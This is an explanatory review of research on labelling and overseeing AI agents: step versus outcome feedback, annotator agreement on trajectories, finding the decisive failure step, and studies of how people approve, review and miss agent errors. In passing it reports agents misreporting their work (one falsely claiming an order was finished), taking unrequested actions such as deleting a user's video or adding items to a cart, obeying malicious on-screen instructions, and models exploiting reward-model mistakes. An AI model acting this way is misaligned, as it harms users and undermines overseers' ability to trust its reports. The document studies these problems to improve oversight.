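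In training, a simulated judge compared the total task reward of the two clips. After 2,000 choices, the robot opened a door in 78% of attempts, compared with 29% for PEBBLE. After 10,000 choices, it succeeded in almost 100%, compared with 93% for PEBBLE. The simulated judge can compare reaching with pulling as easily as it compares two clips of the same stage, so the gain must come from more informative pairs. Matching the stages might help human judges more, because it would also make the choice easier, but the training runs didn't test that.

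### Judging progress as better, same or worse

A rater can also watch one episode and mark where the agent makes progress, instead of comparing two clips. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ARM* for a two-armed robot that takes a towel from a pile, folds it and puts it in a box. Annotators marked whether each stretch brought the task closer to completion, set it back or changed nothing. In the alternative method, they marked where each of the eight subtasks began and ended.

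In a test with five annotators, one person labelled 250 samples per eight-hour shift when judging progress (about 1.9 minutes each) and 100 when marking boundaries (about 4.8 minutes each). Unlike a list of boundaries, progress labels can also record a setback inside a subtask, such as a fold that comes undone.

Mao and colleagues trained a reward model on the human progress labels and used it to label more recordings. The real robot then succeeded in 92.3% of attempts, compared with 78.5% for an earlier system based on subtask boundaries. The two systems' reward models also differed in design, so the labels may account for only part of the gain. A new way of weighting the training examples raised the success rate to 99.4%.

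Progress labels, like a count of completed subgoals, would miss the misdirected email in the expense report because an annotator would mark that stretch as "same".

### Step labels and final answers in mathematics

Researchers have compared step judgements with outcome judgements most directly in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that, on school-level problems, training on final answers produced about as many correct answers as training on steps and needed less labelling. But to get correct reasoning too, they needed either human feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.4% of those from their best system had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

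Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder, competition-style problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a language model. Each reward model then chose the best of 1,860 attempts at each test problem. The model trained on the step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on automatically checked answers. The two had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on the same solutions, with a large reward model providing the labels in place of people. Step labels again produced the better reward model.

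Later work tried to get step labels without human annotators. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) had a model finish each partial solution several times and scored the latest step by how often the result was correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that labels made this way generally worked less well than labels from people or from a language model that judged the steps directly. Scores based on completions measure the chance of success after a step, which can be high even when the step is wrong because the model can recover from a mistake. The household-task experiments with JEV found a similar difference between asking whether an action helped and asking how likely success was.

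Strong results in mathematics also do not require step labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to solve difficult problems mainly from automatic checks of its final answers. Its developers had also tried rewarding individual steps, but they found steps hard to define and hard to check, and the model could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Training on final answers is safer in mathematics than in office work, because a wrong line in a proof does no harm outside the proof.

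## What annotators of agent trajectories agree on

A competent reader can usually tell whether a line in a mathematical solution is correct, but an agent's click or tool call is harder to judge because how good it is depends on what was on the screen, what the user wanted and sometimes what the agent did later. Since 2025, several research groups have had people label agent trajectories, mostly to test automated judges, and some have measured how well the annotators agreed.

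### Agreement by unit and by question

In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang and colleagues), annotators answered four questions about each step of a desktop task. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two experts marked each step as helpful, neutral or harmful in runs where agents answered research questions, called software functions or served customers. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026), three annotators judged whether each action of a computer-use agent served the user's task. If it didn't, they recorded whether the agent was obeying a malicious instruction on the screen, causing harm through its own mistake, or doing something irrelevant.

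Two other studies asked annotators about whole episodes. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) had two developers find the earliest decisive step in failed coding runs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) had people judge both the outcome of web tasks and how well the agent had acted.

| Unit | Question | Source | Sample | Raters and preparation | Kappa |
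|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Which subgoal does it target? | Wang and colleagues, *OSWorld-Pro* | 305 episodes, about 16,800 steps | Two per episode, with experience of similar work, after tests and two sample tasks | 0.99 |
| Step | Does it complete the subgoal? | Same | Same | Same | 0.94 |
| Step | Does it advance the subgoal? | Same | Same | Same | 0.87 |
| Step | Is the subgoal feasible? | Same | Same | Same | 0.85 |
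| Step | Does it serve the task, and if not, what is wrong? | Ning and colleagues | 558 episodes, 2,264 steps | Three, with written guidelines | 0.84 |
| Step | Is it helpful, neutral or harmful? | Fan and colleagues | 1,000 episodes, 8,509 steps | Two experts, after a tutorial and a test, with labels from three models to consult | 0.77 |
| Failed episode | Which step was the earliest decisive one? | Wang, Xie and Huo | 102 episodes | Two developers who had helped write the guidelines | 0.78 |
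| Episode | Would a reasonable user consider the task done? | Rosset and colleagues | 103 episodes | Two, after ten practice episodes | 0.57 |
| Episode | Did the agent act well? | Same | Same | Same | 0.45 |
| Episode | Did it earn at least 80% of the points on a list of criteria? | Same | Same | Same | 0.36 |

Differences in agreement between sources in the table can't be attributed to the unit alone, because the groups chose different agents and tasks, trained their raters differently, and removed different kinds of difficult material before labelling began. Ning and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more raters, while the others report Cohen's. Only rows from the same source can be compared fairly, and no group asked the same question about both steps and whole episodes.

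### Narrow and broad questions

People often dispute whether step labels are reliable or subjective, and both sides can cite the table. Some of its kappas for step labels are above 0.8, which supports reliability. Rosset and colleagues conclude that judging the process is more subjective than judging the outcome, but they asked both questions about whole episodes, so their result shows the effect of changing the question while the unit stays the same.

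The annotators disagreed about the outcome of 21 of the 103 runs and the process of 28. With so few runs, each kappa has a standard error of about 0.09, so part of the gap may be due to chance. Both questions also required judgment. To judge the outcome, annotators had to decide what a reasonable user would accept, for example whether an OpenTable booking would do when the user asked for Resy. To judge the process, they had to separate the agent's mistakes from obstacles outside its control, such as a sold-out product or a login page.

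Scoring the process against a list of criteria didn't improve agreement. When the researchers set the pass mark at 80% of the points, the annotators disagreed about 32 runs. Their scores correlated at 0.62 and differed by 21 percentage points on average, so some of the disagreements were probably between fairly similar scores on either side of the pass mark.

The four *OSWorld-Pro* questions show the same effect for steps. Annotators almost always agreed about which subgoal a step targeted, because they worked from a fixed list and had only three options. A step could continue the subgoal the agent was last working on, move to the next one, or target none. With about nine subgoals in 55 steps, annotators mainly had to notice when the agent moved on.

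Progress and feasibility are more open to interpretation. Wang and colleagues give the example of a step that adds a function to a program but introduces a bug. One person could count that step as progress while another might not. Similarly, a subgoal may look impossible until somebody opens the submenu that contains the right option.

The kappas and the share of steps that received each label together imply that annotators disagreed about progress on roughly 6% of steps, about feasibility on 4%, and about completion and the targeted subgoal on 1% each. Feasibility has the lowest kappa, even though annotators disagreed more often about progress, because they considered about 85% of steps feasible, which raised chance agreement.

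Automated judges also did worse on the questions about progress and feasibility. On a 100-point measure of agreement with the human labels, the model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97 for the targeted subgoal and 94 for completion, while a human reviewer scored 98 on both. The model scored 75 for progress and 62 for feasibility, while the reviewer scored 94 and 92.

Ning and colleagues narrowed their broad-sounding question with guidelines that required annotators to accept any action that could plausibly support the user's goal, even if it was inefficient or unsuccessful. Most of the remaining disagreement was about how severe a harm was.

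The choice of material also made their task easier. One annotator first removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty area. Many of the deviations were obvious because the researchers had kept only attacks that succeeded and had inserted harmful actions into otherwise normal runs. As a result, 44% of the labelled steps were deviations. Before inserting these actions, they had found only 158 deviations that weren't caused by attacks, about a sixth of them harmful. People labelling ordinary office work would see far fewer clear cases, and their kappa could be lower even if they were equally careful.

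### Rules that settle a disagreement in advance

Fan and colleagues told annotators to mark as harmful every step that depends on an earlier error, until the agent corrects the error or starts unrelated work. Under this rule, step 26 in the expense report, which multiplied correctly but used the wrong exchange rate, counts as harmful, as do all the other steps from 23 to 30.

Such a rule can raise kappa without making raters agree about anything new. Suppose two raters both flag steps 23 and 44 of the expense report, and the second also flags the needless rereading of receipts at step 52. They agree on 59 of 60 steps, and kappa is 0.79. Under the rule, both also flag steps 24 to 30. They still disagree only about step 52, but kappa rises to 0.94 because flags are now more common. The rule can also lower kappa. If the raters had disagreed about step 23, the rule would have turned that one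 disagreement into eight.

Rosset and colleagues use nearly the opposite rule, judging each part of the work by the information the agent had at the time. In one of their examples, the task was to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname. The agent chose Timberlake when the answer was Kirkpatrick. It lost points for that mistake but not for looking up Timberlake's net worth afterwards.

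In the expense report, that rule would accept step 26. Ning and colleagues would probably accept even step 23, since copying the wrong rate was a genuine attempt to do the task, but they would reject the email at step 44 as harmful. Even if annotators reached a kappa of 0.8 under each rule, the rules could produce quite different labels for the same trajectory. A developer therefore needs to check what each dataset counts as an error before combining step labels from several datasets.

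### Finding the decisive step

Developers who want to fix an agent often need to know which step caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset built from 184 failures of multi-agent systems. Annotators looked for the decisive step, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the failure.

Three experts divided the failures among themselves and marked the answers they were unsure about, which made up 15% to 30% of each expert's answers. They settled the uncertain cases through discussion and then checked each other's work. Since only one expert labelled each failure at first, there is no agreement coefficient for the whole dataset.

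Some of the difficulty was practical. If an agent failed to find a fact online, the annotator might have to visit the website to check whether the agent had overlooked the fact or the site didn't contain it. Annotators also had to decide which of several mistakes was the most serious.

The first deviation in a run isn't always the decisive step. Suppose the agent preparing the expense report corrects the exchange rate at step 31 as before, but charges the report to the wrong project at step 58, and the task fails. The first deviation is the wrong exchange rate at step 23, but the decisive step is step 58, because even with the right rate from the start, the agent would have charged the report to the wrong project.

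The definition in Who&When leaves this unclear. It keeps everything before the corrected step unchanged and adjusts the later actions "to ensure correctness". If that includes correcting unrelated later mistakes, fixing step 23 would also lead to success, and the earliest mistake would nearly always count as decisive. If the agent instead continues on its own after the correction, only step 58 qualifies. Two careful annotators could disagree because they imagine different continuations.

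*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by defining the root cause as the earliest action that the agent doesn't undo and without which the task could still have been completed. This rules out step 23, because the agent repaired its effects.

Their data also show why annotators need to see the later steps. They labelled 619 failures of six computer-use agents, and in 602 of them the error became evident by the end of the run. The median delay between the error and the first evidence of it was 17 steps, and in 60% of these runs that evidence appeared only at the final step. In one run, the user asked for his usual order from a restaurant. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3 and built on that mistake until step 43, when it falsely reported that it had finished. Someone who judged each action as it happened could easily have missed an error like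 this.

The developers in *TrajAudit* agreed on the decisive step much more than the uncertainty in Who&When might suggest, with a kappa of 0.78. The trajectories averaged about 50 steps, so two people would rarely choose the same step by chance. If the kappa treats each step as a separate category, the developers therefore chose the same step in roughly four out of five runs. The guidelines helped by telling them to mark a step only once the agent had settled on a wrong direction, and to ignore wrong ideas it was only exploring.

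Wang, Xie and Huo had also removed most of the difficult cases. They began with 500 runs and dropped those whose task descriptions were ambiguous or left out requirements that were tested. Of the remaining 364, they kept only the 102 with exactly one failing test, because runs with several failing tests might have failed for several reasons. The high agreement therefore applies to failures chosen partly because they were likely to have a single cause.

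To check the labels, the researchers took 30 runs, corrected the marked step and let the agent continue. All 30 then succeeded. This is good evidence that correcting the marked step could make the run succeed, but it doesn't rule out that correcting an earlier step would have worked too. The corrections could also give the agent a lot of help, for example by replacing a wrong diagnosis of the bug with the right one. An agent given that diagnosis ten steps later might also succeed. Correcting a randomly chosen step in the same runs would show how much the choice of step mattered.

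*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether there is a single right answer to which step caused a failure. Three experts independently read 289 trajectories, most of them failures, and marked every step they thought had caused the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 56.1% were marked by only one, 27.8% by two and 16.2% by all three.

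These percentages make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was, because each additional expert can add steps that nobody else marked. They imply that when one expert marked a step, another given expert also marked it about 48% of the time, which is still low. Unlike the *TrajAudit* developers, these experts could choose several steps and worked on runs that hadn't been filtered for a single failing test.

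In and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different views of how the agents should have worked. One expert may expect a system to search the web first, while another also accepts writing a program. The researchers therefore keep all the answers and rank the steps by how many experts marked them. A developer can start with the steps that all three experts marked and treat the others as steps that are problems only under some strategies.

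This approach is useful when the annotators' reasons show a difference of opinion. But some of the steps that only one expert marked may be faults the other two overlooked. The translators studied by Riley and colleagues also missed many errors the first time. Asking each expert to review the steps that only the others had marked would help separate oversights from differences of opinion. An expert who still rejects a mark after reading the reason for it probably has a different standard.

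### How long labelling takes

The time needed to label a step varies so much between projects that there is no standard figure. *OSWorld-Pro* took more than 5,000 person-hours in total, or at least 18 minutes per step, including time spent correcting the lists of subgoals and a second person's independent labelling. Reviewers also sent a task back for rework if they disagreed with more than 5% of its steps.

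The experts in the study by In and colleagues worked much faster. For trajectories averaging 33 steps, each expert needed about 31 minutes per trajectory, or just under a minute per step. They gave each step a yes-or-no label and wrote an explanation only if they considered the step a cause of failure. Shorter trajectories, averaging 8 steps, took 14 minutes, which is more time per step, probably because the expert had to understand the task however short the trajectory was. The whole project took about 346 expert-hours because three people read every trajectory.

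Choosing just one decisive step wasn't much quicker. The three Who&When experts spent 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, including their discussions. An annotator has to read much of the run to find its decisive step, so asking for only one label saves little reading.

### Verdicts that change after a machine gives its own

Rosset and colleagues tested how annotators respond to the verdict of an automated judge, the Universal Verifier. The annotators first judged each run on their own, then saw the verifier's verdict and its scores on the list of criteria, and said whether they agreed.

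The annotators changed 34 of their outcome verdicts, or 16.6%. In 31 cases they changed a success to a failure, in line with the verifier, and only one change went against it. They also changed 25 process verdicts, 24 of them towards the verifier.

One explanation is that the verifier found errors that people had missed. An annotator described a run in which the user wanted the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator trusted the agent's answer because the agent had set the right filters, but a cheaper car was visible in the results. In another run, the agent said a parcel pickup point offered services that didn't appear in any screenshot, and the annotator accepted them because they sounded plausible.

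Anyone can check such errors against the screenshots, and the annotators didn't always defer to the verifier. It rejected 62% of the runs they counted as successes before seeing its verdicts, and 35% of the runs they counted as successes afterwards.

The other explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has been given. The experiment can't rule this out, because no annotators looked again without seeing a verdict, and none were shown a deliberately false one. In the translation study, reviewers accepted some of the false error marks researchers had planted. If trajectory annotators also accept false verdicts, some of the 31 changes from success to failure could be wrong.

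Agreement between the two annotators rose slightly, from 79.6% to 82.5% of runs. But kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53 because verdicts of success had become rarer, which raised chance agreement from about 0.53 to 0.63. People would agree more often under both explanations, so the small rise doesn't favour either.

This distinction affects how far one can trust the verifier. Its outcome kappa was 0.39 against the verdicts people gave on their own and 0.58 against the verdicts they gave after seeing the verifier's. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57. Rosset and colleagues rely on the 0.58 figure when they report that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That figure is too high if many of the changed verdicts were due to anchoring, while 0.39 is too low if the changes were corrections.

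Fan and colleagues showed their expert annotators labels from three models before the annotators had given any of their own, so we can't count how many labels the models influenced. The researchers added the models' labels and the official solutions because annotators had disagreed too much on complex tasks in pilot studies. They argue that the annotators remained independent, since the final labels matched each model on only 67% to 72% of steps. The annotators matched each other on 89% of steps, so they clearly didn't copy any one model. But both annotators saw the same suggestions, which could have pushed them towards the same answer when a step was unclear.

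A better test would have annotators take a second look after being randomly assigned to see no verdict, the verifier's real verdict, or a plausible but false one. Changes made without a verdict would show how many errors people find by themselves, and how often they accept false verdicts would measure anchoring.

### What an outcome label misses

In one run from Ning and colleagues, the user wanted the agent to remove the subtitles from a video and save them in a separate file. The agent saved the subtitles, confirmed that the file was complete and then deleted the video, apparently to tidy up. A check for the subtitle file alone would have passed the run. The researchers had inserted the deletion, so the run doesn't show how often agents do this.

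Rosset and colleagues found a milder case in a real run. The user asked the agent to compare shipping options for a car part at two shops, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart. When judging the outcome, they count unrequested changes like this as failures because a user wouldn't forgive them. The verifier checks for them in a separate pass over the trajectory because criteria written before the run can't cover every side effect, a weakness that clinical checklists shared.

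With such a definition, a single verdict on the episode can include side effects if the judge reads the trajectory and notices them. Step labels help only if annotators are asked about harm, and none of the four *OSWorld-Pro* questions covers it.

People can also miss errors in the result itself. An expert on Rosset's team reviewed 30 runs that annotators of an earlier dataset, AgentRewardBench, had labelled as successes, and judged 8 to be failures. In one, the user wanted the item on a page whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose one with a phone screenshot. The expert used different guidelines, so some of the 8 may reflect a stricter definition of success.

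Outcome labels also hide wasted work. Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal in one *OSWorld-Pro* task, but at one point it took 59 steps that had nothing to do with the goal.

The labels from Fan and colleagues show how poorly an episode's outcome describes its individual steps.

| Kind of task | Incorrect steps in successful runs | Correct steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several facts | 14.0% | 25.5% |
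| Web research | 12.4% | 27.1% |
| Calling software functions | 3.8% | 64.3% |
| Customer service | 8.0% | 47.3% |

Successful customer-service runs had 12.6 steps on average, so about one step per run was incorrect. In failed runs that called software functions, nearly two thirds of the steps were correct, so labelling every step as bad because the run had failed would make most of the labels wrong. Under the rule about dependent errors, some of the incorrect steps repeat one mistake, so the table counts affected steps rather than separate mistakes.

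The share of correct steps can also be misleading. The smallest agent in the study, Qwen3-4B, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to give up early on difficult tasks, before it could make many mistakes.

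## Studies of people overseeing agents at work

Researchers pay annotators to read every step of a trajectory, and the annotators still disagree about some of the labels. Overseers have usually handed over a task so they can do something else, but they must decide whether to accept the work, correct it or stop the agent. Surveys, usage records, interviews and a few experiments show how much of a run overseers look at and which errors they miss.

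### How far agents run before a person steps in

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They analysed 86 survey responses about systems in production or a pilot phase. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said it takes fewer than five. The interviewed teams said they set such limits deliberately to keep agents reliable.

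A limit of ten steps would divide the expense report into the same six segments as the fixed cuts. But a person who checked the work after step 50 would be six steps too late to stop the email. Some teams therefore require a person's approval before particular actions. In one case, an agent recommends repairs to a live system, and engineers decide whether to carry them out.

Asked how their teams evaluate agents, 74% of survey respondents chose human evaluation, 52% a language model as judge and 42% fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, so 74% is the share who use human evaluation, although the paper's abstract says that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". The paper describes this evaluation as experts, operators or users checking outputs for correctness, which suggests that much of it judges outcomes.

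Only 31 people answered that question, so even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. For the question about steps, it would be about 12 points. The sample wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through their own networks and events. The survey is good evidence that short runs with human checks were common in 2025, but not good evidence of exactly how common they were.

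Coding agents often do more between check-ins. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. A typical session had about four prompts, and the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words after each, so a user would have nearly 10,000 words to read. A language model that classified the decisions in each session attributed about 70% of the planning decisions to the user, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

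### Approving single actions

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Each answer was a judgement of a single step, made before the step happened. Stopping the email in the expense report would have required such a judgement, but if the agent had asked before every action, the email would have been its 44th request.

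According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people click through the requests without reading them.

The two percentages describe units of different sizes, though. Someone who independently rejects 3% of requests has a 39% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁶) of rejecting at least one of sixteen. People could therefore object as much to sixteen actions reviewed one at a time as to a single plan that covers them. Most commands are also safe, so even attentive users would approve nearly all of them.

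An experiment in the same report gives better evidence of inattention. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

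The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than people working on their own files. If the dangerous command did not appear at a random point, the testers who had answered 50 requests before seeing it may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was replacing the requests with an automated check, which became the default on most of its plans in August 2026. Even so, a refusal rate this low in such a large sample makes it hard to treat an approval as evidence that someone judged the action.

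Many users had already stopped judging individual actions. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point turned off all approval requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests off.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% to 9% of turns, where a turn is the work that follows one prompt. Experienced users seem to move from approving actions in advance to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong.

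The rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that experienced users watch more closely. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, a prompt led to about five actions when the user was a novice at the task and twelve when they were an expert. If turns lengthen in the same way as people gain experience with the tool, interruptions would fall from about 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. Interruptions also don't show how much of the run someone was following, only that they noticed a problem or changed their mind.

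### What developers review

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never read its reasoning during a run. When they noticed a mistake partway through, their attempts to correct the agent often failed. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

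Much of the developers' oversight happened before the agent started on a task. They listed things it must not delete, drafted plans with it and split large tasks into small pieces they could test separately. By splitting the tasks, they also chose the units they would later review. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that these small tasks made live monitoring seem unnecessary, so developers who delegate longer tasks may watch more.

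Most of the discussion was about reviewing the agent's work after it had finished. One developer read and approved every line of code for a larger system, while others barely checked prototypes. Developers were slow to review code they hadn't written, and each correction meant another full review because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. One developer called watching every step "not scalable if I have to move fast".

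The interviews revealed four shortcuts. Developers treated a good plan as evidence of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output and the agent's explanations, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when their answers were similar, although two agents can make the same mistake.

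For the expense report, a plan to collect receipts, convert currencies and submit the form wouldn't mention the email. A test of the totals would pass. Someone skimming the list of actions might notice the email, but only if the recipient's name caught their attention.

Seventeen interviews can show that these shortcuts exist and why people use them, but not how common they are. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all the developers described their own habits rather than being observed. They may have overstated how carefully they review or forgotten checks they do automatically. The usage records avoid that problem, but they don't show what people were thinking when they clicked.

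### Errors that people miss in a step-by-step trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Its interface shows a trace containing the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were already familiar with such agents.

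Participants in the first study ran three tasks at the same time and could intervene. One task was to calculate how much a family with children aged 5 and 2 would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve final answers were wrong. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none found the correct answer. In a pizza-ordering task, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

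Nine participants complained that the trace was too long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts. Their standards also varied and sometimes changed during the work. One person noticed that the agent had returned only five of six suitable tuna recipes but thought that was "probably good enough". An overseer can reasonably accept this result, though a benchmark would count it as a failure.

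The second study tested three types of summary of finished runs, and participants could still see the full trace. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A cited answer explained the result and linked phrases to screenshots. A task specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants then said whether the agent's answer was correct.

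| Summary | Accuracy when the answer was wrong | Accuracy when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Cited answer | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Task specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable, and one wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable". This is the reverse of outcome bias, because a plausible process made the result look better. A flowchart can encourage this mistake by showing that the agent visited a sensible page but not that it misread the price there.

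The ranking of the three summaries is uncertain. People made 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23 on wrong answers, and each summary came with different tasks, so the specification's tasks may have had errors that were easier to spot. People also spent longest with the specification and returned to the original trace more often when using it, partly because they found the summary disconnected from what the agent had done.

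The interface in the third study combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a mark showing whether the agent had met it, failed it or not found enough information, and links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The table gives the averages and Hedges' g, the difference between them in standard deviations. Values around 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large.

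| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The small gain in accuracy was from 35 correct verdicts out of 48 to 37. The published averages also imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The gain came from the right answers, because participants rejected two of them with the standard trace and none with the new interface. So the new interface may have helped people find errors faster, but they didn't find more of them.

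The interval for time is consistent with no effect, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it. The confidence comparison is based on 11 missed errors per interface, some from the same people. With so little data, the study can't establish how large either effect is, but it does give a reason to measure accuracy directly instead of assuming that faster or more confident reviewers are better.

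The requirement marks may explain the increased confidence. The researchers made the marks by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. A list of the same requirements without ticks might not have raised confidence.

Participants in this setting could have done better or worse than people overseeing agents in everyday use. They only had to check answers, and errors were common, which should have kept them alert. But they hadn't chosen the tasks, and someone planning a trip with their own family might be more likely to notice a wrong ticket price.

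### Confident checks that miss the fault

When an agent writes code, a person can test the result as well as read the trace. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect that the supplied checks missed. In the remaining two, it failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent.

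Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly the same whether they had fixed the defect or missed it.

The researchers traced how far each attempt got. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, then completed a second round of three.

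| Stage reached with a silent defect | First round (36 attempts) | Second round (35 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 33 | 32 |
| Tested a risk related to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, including two found by other routes | 10 | 18 |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but much of it couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a cancelled charge wouldn't either, even though cancellations were part of the task. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the balance should be zero. In five attempts, the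 output showed the defect, but participants didn't realise what it meant.

In the second round, participants chose better checks and interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Feedback or practice may have helped. One participant said that failing a task in the first round made them suspect a trap. That suspicion makes sense in an experiment but would be hard to sustain at work, where most tasks contain no planted defect.

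A visible failure may briefly have the same effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. However, only six people experienced the second order, and the tasks differed. Across all orders, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%), so a lasting effect seems unlikely.

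Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants caught one of two silent defects and missed the other, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they caught. But they gave these ratings after finishing, so finding a defect may have made the check seem more thorough. Attempts that ended with a fix also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for the others, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

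The overall success rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the experiment used. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in another. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence of how checking fails than of how often developers miss errors.

Skill also seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents made no clear difference. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents can erode the skills it requires, because people who delegate the work get less practice at it. They also warn that careless oversight could feed back into training. An approval given without thought would then act as a mistaken step label.

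The argument is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues support it mainly with earlier research on automation and other AI tools. The programming experiment shows that more skilled people caught more defects on one occasion, but it doesn't show that anyone's skill declined. To show a decline, researchers would have to test the same developers over months while some of them kept doing the work themselves.

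### Showing detail and asking for a judgement

In the last two Magentic-UI studies, participants gave one verdict on the final answer, whichever display they saw. The researchers varied how much of the process each display showed and how it was organised, but they didn't ask for a verdict on each action or requirement. The flowchart's poor result therefore isn't evidence that judging steps works worse than judging the whole. The physicians in *CQA-EVAL*, by contrast, had to rate each highlighted sentence.

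Users who answer approval requests judge each action, but under different conditions from annotators. The work stops until the user answers, and "yes" is the quickest way to restart it. An annotator has to choose a label for every step, and neither label delays the work. The 97% approval rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the same people would label the same actions afterwards.

An experiment could separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of the information shown by giving everyone the same finished trace and list of requirements. One group would judge only the final answer, a second would first judge each requirement, and a third would first judge each step. All three would then give an overall verdict. If the second group found more errors than the first, the gain would come from having to judge each requirement, since both groups had seen the same information.

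The programming experiment gives some reason to expect such a gain, because 23 of the 71 attempts on silent defects never got beyond generic checks. A form that required a separate test for each requirement would at least have directed those participants to the refunds. But people might also tick off the requirements hastily, as they seem to have done with the approval requests, so an experiment on such a form would need to include some requirements that the agent had failed to meet.

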